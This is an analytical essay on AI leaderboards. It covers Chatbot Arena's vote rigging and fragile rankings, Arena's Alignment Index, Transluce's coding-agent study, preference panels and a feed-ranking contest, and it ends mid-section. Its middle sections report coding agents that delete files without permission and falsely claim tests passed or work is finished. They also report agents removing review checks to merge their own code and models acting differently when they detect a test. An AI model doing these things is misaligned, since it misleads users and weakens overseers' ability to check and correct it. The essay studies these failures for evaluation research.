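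Entering one model and releasing another is a simple kind of cheating that a rule can stop. Tuning a model to voters' taste is harder to object to, since voters are supposed to pick the answer they prefer. If Meta had released the customised version to everyone, its rank would have been accurate, but people would have had a model that was very good at winning short comparisons and, judging by Surge AI's example, annoying to use.

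### How the rules changed

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. They also wanted the site to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, list every retired model, and choose model pairs by the original uncertainty-based rule.

Arena has adopted some of this. Under its rules as of April 2026, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough fresh votes. This is stricter than LMArena's first promise, which was to label scores only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

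Arena's rules now address the Llama 4 problem as well. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and release versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

Arena still lets developers test as many variants as its system can handle, and it shares the results of private tests only with the developer. Fresh votes correct lucky scores reasonably well, but the public can't learn from them how many variants a company tried or what it changed to make voters like the winner.

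### Dishonest votes

A developer could also try to influence the voting itself. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes to avoid disturbing the real site. The researchers had told the organisers about the weakness in September 2024.

Voting only for a favoured model is inefficient, because any one model took part in about 1% of battles. By an earlier estimate, gaining one place this way would take more than 10,000 interactions. But all the scores are connected, so dishonest votes in other battles can also help. Min and colleagues found that hundreds of votes were enough to raise a model's rank this way. In one simulation, a model climbed 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting.

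To limit manipulation, the site caps votes from each internet address, screens for bots and discards votes when an answer reveals the model's identity. Chiang and colleagues also describe a statistical test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier visitors' votes on the same pairs and flags people whose choices are consistently unusual. This should catch crude attacks, but a careful attacker could evade it by mixing in normal votes, and it could flag honest visitors with unusual taste.

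Min and colleagues tested several defences in their simulations and still called for stronger ones. Their results show what an attacker could do, but they are not evidence that a developer has done it. Arena has collected many more votes since then, so a few hundred bad ones should matter less, but the leading models are now so close that a small shift can change their order.

### A lead that depended on two votes

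The top of the ranking can be fragile even if everyone votes honestly. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used older public data in which two versions of GPT-4 held the top places.

Removing two votes out of 57,477 was enough to change which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker opponents, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets count heavily under the Bradley–Terry model. If a model should win 95% of its battles against an opponent, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it. A single unusual or mistaken vote can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones.

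Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other rankings:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena (models that interpret images) | 28 | 29,845 |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 |
| MT-bench, with human judges | 92 | 3,355 |

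The MT-bench ranking was much more robust, and Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compared only six models, so the leader may simply have been further ahead.

The check deliberately picks the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never change it. The basketball result shows that this sensitivity comes from two competitors being nearly tied and isn't peculiar to chatbots or careless voters. So the finding casts little doubt on whether the top GPT-4 models were better than the model in 43rd place, but a company that advertised first place was relying on a ranking that two visitors could have reversed.

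### What a high rank says about alignment

The organisers have a good case for listening to voters. People bring their own questions, including many that no test designer would have thought of, and they know best what they wanted. Chiang and colleagues found fairly high agreement between voters and graduate students who checked the facts. LMArena adds that testing models before release gives ordinary people some influence over what companies build.

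A high rank in Chatbot Arena is decent evidence that a model interprets requests correctly and answers them in a way people like, which is part of alignment. A model that ignored instructions or lectured its users would struggle to reach the top ten.

Critics reply that voters reward the appearance of a good answer. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer with an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge AI sells human judgements, so it has an interest in making volunteers look bad. Its disagreement with voters also doesn't prove they were wrong, especially when two answers are about equally good. The students' checks were more favourable to the voters.

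Landgrebe and Smith make a narrower criticism in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions, and leave out long tasks with serious consequences. This criticism doesn't depend on their broader thesis that human-level artificial intelligence is mathematically impossible, which is much harder to accept. The short conversations in the early data support the criticism, as does the site's limit of 12,000 characters per prompt, which rules out many long documents.

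Voters also tend to ask about what interests them. Singh and colleagues repeat an observation that, in 33,000 published Arena conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. This is harmless if a chatbot's intended users share the voters' interests, but it matters more if a health service or a school treats the rank as proof of general quality.

For some parts of alignment, votes could even favor the worse behavior. If someone asks for help with something harmful, the model that refuses will probably lose that person's vote. Someone who asks a question based on a false premise may prefer the model that accepts it. Arena tested for this second problem separately in March 2026 by giving more than 80 models questions that made no sense. Depending on the model, they clearly pushed back on 2% to 91% of the questions. A developer that wants to know whether its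 model accepts false premises would be unwise to rely on votes.

It is also hard to tell from a model's rank which alignment method worked, because the leading models differ in size, data and much else. The private variants could be far more informative, because a developer that tests several versions of one base model, each trained differently, is running nearly a controlled comparison, which the public leaderboard lacks. At present only the developer sees the results. If Arena published those scores with a short description of what had changed, outsiders could learn which training methods win votes, and then check whether the same methods also make models more flattering or less accurate.

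## Arena's Alignment Index: misconduct counted in live agent sessions

On 8 October 2026 Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they misbehave while working for real users, rather than by which answers people like. An agent is a language model that can act as well as talk, for example by running commands, editing files and searching the web. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for that day lists unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion as examples of the failures the index counts. False attribution means crediting a fact or statement to the wrong source, and deceptive completion means saying that something is finished when it isn't.

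The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that newer generations did better than older ones. Some leading models had still deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran. The Chinese technology news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) lists several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

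### How a session becomes a score

In Agent Mode, a visitor to Arena's site gives an agent a job, such as fixing a program or analysing accounts. The visitor can correct the agent along the way, approve or disapprove of each turn with a button, and download the results. People submitted 160,480 tasks in one week, according to Arena's description of the general agent ranking it launched in June 2026. Writing code was the largest category (17.5%), followed by research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%).

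For each session, Arena's system picks the main model at random. The general ranking then gives the model a score on each of several measures, such as whether the user approved the finished task:

score = (average result in the model's sessions) − (average result if all models had equal shares of the sessions)

If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and the equal-share average was 62%, the model would score +8 points. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, calculates a 95% margin of error for each estimate, and ranks models overall by their average score across the measures.

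Arena's short description of the Alignment Index doesn't cover who or what identifies the misconduct, how anyone checks those labels, how Arena combines the different rates, or how large the margins of error are. The random assignment from the June method probably applies here too, since the index is one of Arena's agent rankings, but that method doesn't resolve these questions.

The ranking could easily depend on how the rates are combined. Suppose model A takes unauthorised actions in 1% of sessions, misattributes something in 3% and falsely reports completion in 5%, while the rates for model B are 3%, 3% and 2%. A simple average puts B ahead (2.7% against 3%), even though B takes unauthorised actions, such as deleting a file without permission, in three times as many sessions. Someone whose agent has access to the only copy of their accounts should probably prefer A.

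If Arena divided the sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300, which gives a misconduct rate of 2% a margin of error of about half a percentage point either way. That is enough sessions to tell a rate of 2% from 1%, which takes about 2,300 per model at 80% power. Telling 2% from 1.5% takes about 10,800, so the index probably can't separate models whose rates are that close.

By 13 August, Arena (2026) had counted about 1.8 million sessions in its general agent ranking, about 20 times as many as the index covers. A random sample of those sessions would be fine, but one limited to long coding sessions, for example, would measure something narrower.

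### Faults the user never sees

If an agent reports that all the tests pass without having run any, a delighted user may vote for it. But the session log contains no test run, so anyone who reads it can catch the false claim. A reader could also catch the false booking claims in the simulation by Williams and colleagues from a log.

By June, Arena had noticed that agents in Agent Mode usually covered every part of a job with several parts, but occasionally left one unfinished and presented the result as complete. Arena called this "bluffing".

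An agent can also keep its misconduct rate low by doing very little. One that asks permission before every step will rarely exceed its authority, but most people would soon stop using it. A low rate is therefore only impressive if the agent also gets work done, which Arena measures separately. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) combines task completion, praise, response to corrections and command-line reliability. On 22 November, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 13th on this index at its maximum setting. Some of the models above it were new, but others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had been available before the Alignment Index launched.

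### How much depends on the labeller

Someone or something has to decide what counts as misconduct, and a different decision can change the ranking even if the models stay the same. A change to Arena's general agent ranking illustrates this. Until 30 September, Arena measured steerability only by whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This gave agents that made more mistakes more chances to pass, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

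On 12 October Arena changed how it detects failed commands. Its fixed rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real errors, so it switched to a language model as judge. It also began counting failures per command instead of measuring how long an agent took to recover. Many models' scores shifted after these changes. Judging whether a command failed is fairly simple compared with judging whether an agent deceived somebody.

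AI judges are also biased. Arena found that they preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. If a language model from one of the ranked companies labels the sessions, it might be lenient towards that company's models. But Arena's result is about choosing between answers, which is more subjective than deciding whether a test was run.

Even a small error rate matters when misconduct is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of sessions, and the labeller catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The measured rate is

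0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 2.8%

and about a third of the flagged sessions are innocent. Now take a better-behaved model with a true rate of 1%, whose long and confident summaries lead the labeller to wrongly flag 2% of its clean sessions. Its measured rate is 2.9%, so it ranks below the worse one. More sessions would not correct this. An organiser would have to check a random sample of each model's sessions by hand, including sessions that the labeller had passed.

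### Transluce's study of coding sessions

The research lab Transluce published its labelling instructions in full two months before the index appeared. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study counted two kinds of misconduct, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports, whether or not the agent meant to lie. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission.

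Claude Opus 5 served as the judge. Claude Fable drafted its instructions, and the researchers edited them, tried them on 100 random sessions and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict, and used the disagreements to revise the instructions again. These steps mainly protect agents from false accusations, so the final counts may be too low. Lies by omission were especially hard to catch, because the judge had to check the whole session to confirm that something had been left out.

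*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* includes worked examples that show how the researchers classified misconduct. In one session, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented a decision each time and saved them all in a file for other agents to follow. The researchers classified this as severe overselling. Another agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The researchers also counted this as overselling, but considered it mild and debatable.

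Whether an action counts as monitor evasion often depends on what the user allowed. An agent that removed a project's review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement had plainly gone too far. Under Transluce's rules, an instruction like "commit this" doesn't authorise an agent to skip the automatic checks on a commit. The user has to name the shortcut or clearly know about it. That seems right to me as a rule for software, but some users in the study watched an agent override protections and then gave it more work, so they may not have minded.

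Zhang found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%, so the study's headline figure of around 2% describes only the public SWE-chat data. When the two collections are combined, each rate is about 1%. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules that an agent could break. The same judge assessed both collections, which suggests that differences in users, tasks and choice of models explain most of the gap between them.

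For the same reason, Zhang warns against using the results to compare models. Each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. If programmers give their best model the riskiest jobs, that model will have the most opportunities to do damage and may look the worst.

### What random assignment fixes

Arena's random assignment largely removes this problem for models that are available at the same time. A model's reputation doesn't affect which jobs it gets, and a user with unusually strict rules is equally likely to get any of the models.

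It doesn't help with models that were available at different times. Arena added versions of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to its general agent ranking between 24 September and 2 October, within two weeks of the index's launch. If the older models' sessions came from the summer, when people may have set different tasks, that difference could explain some of the improvement across generations. Comparing only sessions from the same days would avoid this. The tasks have certainly changed since 27 October, when Arena began letting users connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Agents now have more ways to overstep, so misconduct could rise without any model getting worse.

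Users' behavior after assignment can also distort the comparison, because people may keep giving work to a capable agent but leave a poor one. If two agents each have a 0.5% chance of misbehaving on any task, the one given six tasks per session will misbehave in about 3% of sessions, and the one given two in about 1%. Counting misconduct per task would remove this difference, although the comparison could still be distorted if later tasks are harder.

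Random assignment also doesn't make Arena's visitors representative of other users. The gap between Transluce's two collections shows how much misconduct rates can vary between groups of users. A company could reasonably use the index to choose which agents to try first, but it would need to examine its own sessions to learn how often those agents misbehave in them.

### Selling evaluations and training for the test

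Arena announced the index together with a $200 million funding round that valued the company at $3.1 billion. In the announcement, which IT之家 quotes, Arena argues that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and says it is starting to fill that role. But Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, and this conflict of interest matters more for the index than for the voting leaderboard, where the public picks the winner of each battle. Arena decides what counts as misconduct in the index, and a small change to one definition could move an important customer up or down.

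Arena says in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that anyone can audit its leaderboard because its ranking code is open and some of its data is public. Auditing the Alignment Index would require access to the sessions, which may contain people's private files. It would still help if Arena let independent researchers relabel a random sample in confidence and published how often they disagreed with the original labels.

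Developers have a reason to train their models against the labeller, and Arena's own research suggests that this kind of training can produce improvements that people notice. In November, Arena reported that it had trained a model using rewards from an automated judge that tries out the applications the model builds. The model gained 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning about 57% of votes against its earlier self.

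The result for misconduct could be just as good, since a model that learns to admit it hasn't run the tests is more honest, whatever the developer's motive. But a model could instead learn to run one trivial test so that "tests pass" is technically true, or to leave out awkward facts, which Transluce's judge was worse at detecting than false statements. Publishing the labelling instructions makes it easier to train for either behaviour, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. An organiser could publish them and have people check a few sessions for misconduct that the instructions don't mention.

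### Tests that models recognise

Arena's main argument for measuring conduct in live use is that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would score well and then misbehave in real use. Zhang gives the same reason for studying real sessions.

The argument is strong, especially for everyday faults like overselling, which show up in ordinary work without staging. The claim that models can't recognise Agent Mode is less certain. The tasks are real, but the tools and standing instructions may be distinctive enough for a model to learn that it is on Arena's site. A developer could check by giving its model the same tasks in Arena's set-up and in another company's, then comparing its conduct.

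If agents do something catastrophic once in 100,000 sessions, there is about a 41% chance that the index's 90,000 live sessions contain no example. Arena itself used an offline sandbox for its December ranking of how agents handle dangerous requests, as 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports.

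## Recruited panels in place of volunteers

Arena's rankings depend on the tastes and questions of whoever visits its site. Other organisations have recruited their voters, or at least recorded who they are. Their data give some idea of how much rankings vary between groups of people.

### What open voting sites know about their voters

An open voting site records a lot about each conversation but very little about the user. Chiang and colleagues could report that 77% of Chatbot Arena's early conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, but they had to guess who the users were. Search Arena, the site's web-search section, asked visitors to accept its terms of service but not to log in. Miroyan and colleagues found that traffic rose sharply around major model updates and announcements, which suggests that many visitors follow AI news.

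The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that visitors use its suggested prompts for less than 6% of queries, so they write almost all the questions themselves. But the site requires no account, and schools and universities use it widely, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Pupils and students may cast many of the votes, but without accounts it is hard to tell how many.

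One small check suggests that the choice of voters doesn't always matter much. For *VisionArena* (2024), four PhD students judged several hundred comparisons from the section of Chatbot Arena for models that interpret images. The ranking from their votes had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from visitors' votes. But the students were judging answers to visitors' questions, and they may have more in common with those visitors than the general public does.

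### Reweighting votes to match a population

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B among young people and 45% among old people. If 80% of the voters are young, A wins 57% overall. If 30% are young, A gets 49.5% and loses. A leads whenever more than a third of the voters are young, so site operators who don't know their voters' ages can't tell whether the winner would also win among the public.

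An organiser that does know can use post-stratification. It calculates the result within each group, then averages those results using each group's share of the target population:

overall result = sum of (group's share of the population × result within the group)

For a population that is 30% young, this gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%, even if 80% of the voters were young.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. With 800 young voters and 200 old ones, the unweighted result has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. After reweighting, the margin is about 5 points, because the 200 old voters now account for 70% of the result. The 1,000 votes give about as much precision as 400 from a balanced sample.

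### PRISM

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much groups differ. PRISM, an early attempt to measure this, ran in late 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research. Participants completed a survey about their background and values, then had three kinds of conversation: on anything they liked, on their values, and on something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

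Rankings differed by region. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US.

Those are big moves in a field of 21, but some of the movement is probably noise. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people produced very unstable rankings. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world.

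OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. The two differed in their questions as well as their voters, since PRISM steered people towards subjects such as abortion and religion, while Arena's visitors often asked about code. Topic alone could change how well a model did. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

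The researchers could partly separate differences in taste from differences in topic by looking at people who had asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists. People in clusters like this still disagreed about which answers were good.

### HUMAINE

Prolific now runs its own leaderboard, HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the first version, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. Prolific recruited the participants in 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant picked a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once, then chose an overall winner and compared the models on four specific qualities.

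Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

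Some of these differences must be due to chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, so a model's raw win rate within one group has a margin of error of about 8 points. The statistical model reduces this noise by also using data from the other groups. The remaining noise should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference.

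HUMAINE then applies post-stratification. It gives each model a baseline score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group, and weights the adjustments by census shares. The adjustments are only added together, so the formula can't represent a model that is unusually popular with young Republicans but not with young people or Republicans in general.

A representative panel did not make safety much easier to judge. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked for an overall winner. Most everyday conversations give a model no opportunity to do anything dangerous, regardless of who the user is. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities in specially designed scenarios.

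By July 2026 the leaderboard covered 54 models. Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that fewer than 3% of 116,000 conversations were requests for technical help. This helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI built for difficult reasoning and long agentic tasks, came 38th. GPT-5.6 Terra, designed for everyday business tasks, averaged 24th across the American groups and 27th across the British ones. The gap is small, given that these were first-day results.

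### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its voters are contributors to Scale's data-labelling platform, who get a free chat app with many models. The app occasionally asks them to compare an answer from their current model with one from another, unnamed model. They can skip the comparison before seeing either answer. Scale verifies users and allows each person one account.

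SEAL Showdown's user base is global but far from representative of any country's population. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 32.3% of users are in Asia, the median age is 31, only 7.4% are 55 or over, and 88.6% have a college degree. Gu nevertheless advertises "representative rankings from a global user base" in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025). The ranking formula adjusts for the length, formatting and loading time of answers, but not for who is voting.

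According to Gu, ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude on the other continents, with Gemini also tied in Africa and Oceania. All three tied among people over 50. These ties are weaker evidence than they look because Showdown, like Chatbot Arena, lets models share a rank when their margins of error overlap, and small groups have wide margins. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users in the data (8.6% and 2.1%), so Gemini could tie for the lead there without being any more popular than it is elsewhere. The age result is more credible because HUMAINE also found that older people liked Gemini.

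Ratings also varied by profession. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons and found that software engineers rated Claude 4.5 models higher on coding tasks than other users did. Adding profession to the ranking formula improved its fit by 393 on a standard test statistic, compared with about 209 expected by chance. The improvement was still 305 after controlling for prompt topic.

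The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is spread over so many comparisons that it barely helps predict any single vote. It may also reflect what people ask more than what they like. For example, about 61% of medical professionals' questions about their own field were highly difficult, and controlling for topic doesn't remove differences in difficulty.

The two panels agreed on at least one model. In November 2025 Scale AI reported that Showdown users consistently ranked GPT-5 well below other models, and by July 2026 it was 42nd on HUMAINE. OpenAI's more conversational models did better on both leaderboards. The panels reacted similarly even though HUMAINE's was made up of Americans and Britons recruited to match a population and Showdown's of highly educated data workers around the world.

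### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting can't estimate the preferences of a group that cast no votes, such as Nigerian farmers in a panel that recruited none. HUMAINE's main results cover only two countries, and PRISM excluded people who don't speak English.

Very small groups are almost as difficult as missing ones. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalyses HUMAINE votes on 15 models, and the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 of them. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so this group contributed about 13 votes per pair.

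Reweighting also assumes that the people who took part resemble the others in their group. A 70-year-old who does online surveys may be much more comfortable with chatbots than most 70-year-olds, and giving that person's vote more weight then makes the results less representative. Differences within groups can be larger than differences between them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), knowing people's demographics and experience with AI didn't improve predictions of which answers they would reward. A model's average rank can therefore depend on the voters' ages even when age is little help in predicting what a particular person wants.

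### Paying people to vote

Pay creates its own selection effect. PRISM and HUMAINE both paid £9 an hour, which excludes most people who are too busy or too well paid to find that worthwhile. Pay also changes what participants do, because they have to think of a question to ask, whereas volunteers usually arrive with one.

HUMAINE uses an AI monitor to catch one-word messages and obvious repetition, and it removed less than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings. But the monitor can't easily detect someone who asks polite questions about a holiday they don't plan to take. A direct test would compare how paid and unpaid people of similar ages judge the same models on the same topics.

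It is less clear whether Showdown's contributors count as volunteers. Gu told Bloomberg that participation was "voluntary and unpaid" (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025), but contributors get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. That probably attracts people who already use AI heavily.

Yupp made payment central to its product. It opened in June 2025 with $33 million from investors and let people compare more than 500 models for free. Users earned credits for saying which answer they preferred and why, with more credits for better feedback. They could spend the credits on the models or exchange them for cash or cryptocurrency (SiliconANGLE, *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*, 2025). *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025), published for crypto reward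 hunters the day after the launch, told readers to "Think Like Yupp, Not Like a Bot" and explained what kinds of activity would make them look like top contributors.

Paying more for good feedback should discourage random clicking, but it also gives people a reason to write whatever the system scores highly. Payment may also have affected Yupp's early results, which showed a strong preference for fast models, according to Jimmy Lin, a University of Waterloo professor and Yupp's chief scientist. People who earn credits by voting have a reason to dislike waiting. Showdown's users, who earned nothing per vote, slightly favoured answers that took longer to load. The two sites also tested different models in different ways, so payment is only a possible explanation for the difference.

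Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and closed in March 2026. Failory's *Paid to use AI* argues that Yupp's data was useful but not essential, because AI companies increasingly wanted feedback from PhDs and other specialists. The closure is evidence about what developers would pay for, but it gives little indication of whether the votes were honest.

### Whose preferences should count

Even a perfectly representative sample requires a choice of which population to represent. One view is that a product's current users should decide, because they know what they need from it. For example, a software engineer choosing a coding assistant will learn more from other engineers than from a representative panel that rarely asks technical questions. But current users are mostly people the product already suits. Petrova and colleagues worry that developers who tune models on feedback from young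 enthusiasts will keep making models for that group.

Consulting the general public avoids that loop and seems the fairest basis for a model that a government or school system will give to everyone. But the most popular model may not be most people's favourite. In PRISM's American sample, no model was the top choice more than 45% of the time, even when it competed with only three others.

An average rating can also hide that some groups are worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels that each picked a model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that the population as a whole rated higher than those picked by representative panels of the same size, so an organiser who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. But non-white people were worse off with those models. Both results probably arise because all 100 votes in an all-white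 panel reflect the majority's taste.

This is the best argument for giving extra weight to the people most exposed to harm, who may recognise a problem that others miss. However, somebody has to decide who those people are, and the people chosen may like what harms them. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want humanlike chatbots despite evidence that such designs can do harm. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the most vulnerable users were the ones who rewarded the dangerous advice. Asking exposed people what happened to them is therefore safer than asking which answer they preferred. X's ranking of AI note writers instead rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

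An organiser can leave part of the choice to its readers by publishing results for each group. Prolific releases HUMAINE's data, so a school or a hospital can apply its own weights. Scale keeps Showdown's votes private to stop developers from training on them. This makes the ranking harder to game, but outsiders can see results only for the groups that Scale chooses to report.

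## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: entrants judged by effects on users

A contest can also measure how entries affect users instead of how much users like them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley tried this with social media in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Large platforms use feed-ranking algorithms to choose which posts a person sees and in what order, based mostly on how likely people are to click, comment or keep watching. The center asked for algorithms that would leave people better informed, happier or less hostile to their political opponents, and tested five of them on thousands of Americans around the 2024 presidential election.

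### Judges picked the winners before the trial

Stray and colleagues published the open call for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge in January 2024, with $60,000 in prizes. Anyone could submit a program that reordered, removed or added posts in a list. The challenge received 21 entries, and a panel of academic judges chose eight finalists. Each finalist was to get $1,000 and a month to make its program fast and secure enough to run. The organisers promised to split another $50,000 among the teams that succeeded, so no prize money depended on how an algorithm affected users.

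The judges looked for a plausible theory of why an algorithm would change people's knowledge, well-being or attitudes, and considered whether the change was desirable and likely to be big enough to detect. The organisers had hoped to test up to five winners but settled on three because recruiting participants was expensive. They added two algorithms of their own choice, which used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped pay for testing them.

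The contest therefore never ranked entrants by users' approval, so nobody could win by flattering people. One finalist, Jana Lasser, proposed a feed that would warn users against scrolling further once it ran out of good posts. A contest that rewarded time spent would have ranked that idea last, though it didn't reach the trial in this contest. Users still had some indirect influence, because the organizers warned entrants in the rules not to annoy people so much that they quit.

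### How the extension changed people's feeds

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but they can change what appears on a volunteer's screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension, a small program added to a web browser.

When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension requested the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. The participant's assigned algorithm rearranged the list, and the extension displayed the result. Adverts and posts without text stayed where they were. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, and the server always waited half a second before replying, so that no group had a faster feed than another.

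An algorithm could only rearrange the posts the platform had already picked or insert public posts that the researchers had collected in advance. If Facebook's first 50 posts for someone were all provocative, reordering them couldn't bring up a calm one from further down.

The extension assigned each person at random to one of the five algorithms or to a control group twice the size of each of the other groups. Participants saw their normal feeds for at least two weeks. They answered a survey when they signed up and received two more, one in the week before the election and one shortly before the inauguration in January 2025.

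In August 2024, before the first algorithms were switched on, the researchers registered ten primary outcomes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, lists them:

- mental health
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about the other side's support for violence
- affective polarisation
- empathy between the parties
- political knowledge
- meaningful connection on the platforms
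- other experiences on the platforms
- negative emotions
- social media use

The team later changed this plan. It merged the two outcomes about platform experiences, which came from the same questionnaire, and dropped one engagement measure after a software fault spoiled the count of Facebook posts viewed.

The trial ran for about six months, but participants had less exposure to the algorithms than that before the final survey. The Jigsaw algorithms started on 6 September. The three contest winners started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. Their Facebook versions had therefore run for only one or two weeks by the election survey and about 12 weeks by the final survey.

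### The five algorithms

Uprank Bridging, one of the two Jigsaw algorithms, scored each post and comment on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It then sorted the feed by the average score. Posts moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The researchers had planned to include nuance as a seventh quality, but found that their nuance detector mostly responded to long comments.

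Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points for bad qualities:

score = (average of the six good qualities) − ½ × (divisive rhetoric) − ½ × (toxicity)

Divisive rhetoric included fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity included insults and threats. A thoughtful but angry post might score 0.6 for its good qualities and 0.4 each for divisive rhetoric and toxicity. With a total of 0.2, it would rank below a duller post that scored 0.3 and contained nothing bad.

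Challenging Stereotypes, a contest winner, replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted political stereotypes. One model example was the news that Texas produced more solar energy than California. It also looked for posts in which a source the user normally agreed with took a position the user disliked, or the reverse. The idea is that people take an unwelcome point more seriously from their own side.

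Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable. This is a form of bridging, which means rewarding content rated well by people who usually disagree. The ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than from party members. It guessed how the average member of each party would score a post from 1 to 5, and the post needed at least 3 from both. The researchers did not systematically check those guesses, so a poor result for this algorithm could be due to inaccurate guesses rather than to bridging.

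Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets with good reliability ratings, matched to subjects already in the user's feed. Half came from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. The added posts made up at most 15% of what a user saw in a day, and the algorithm removed no posts.

### A small fall in political hostility

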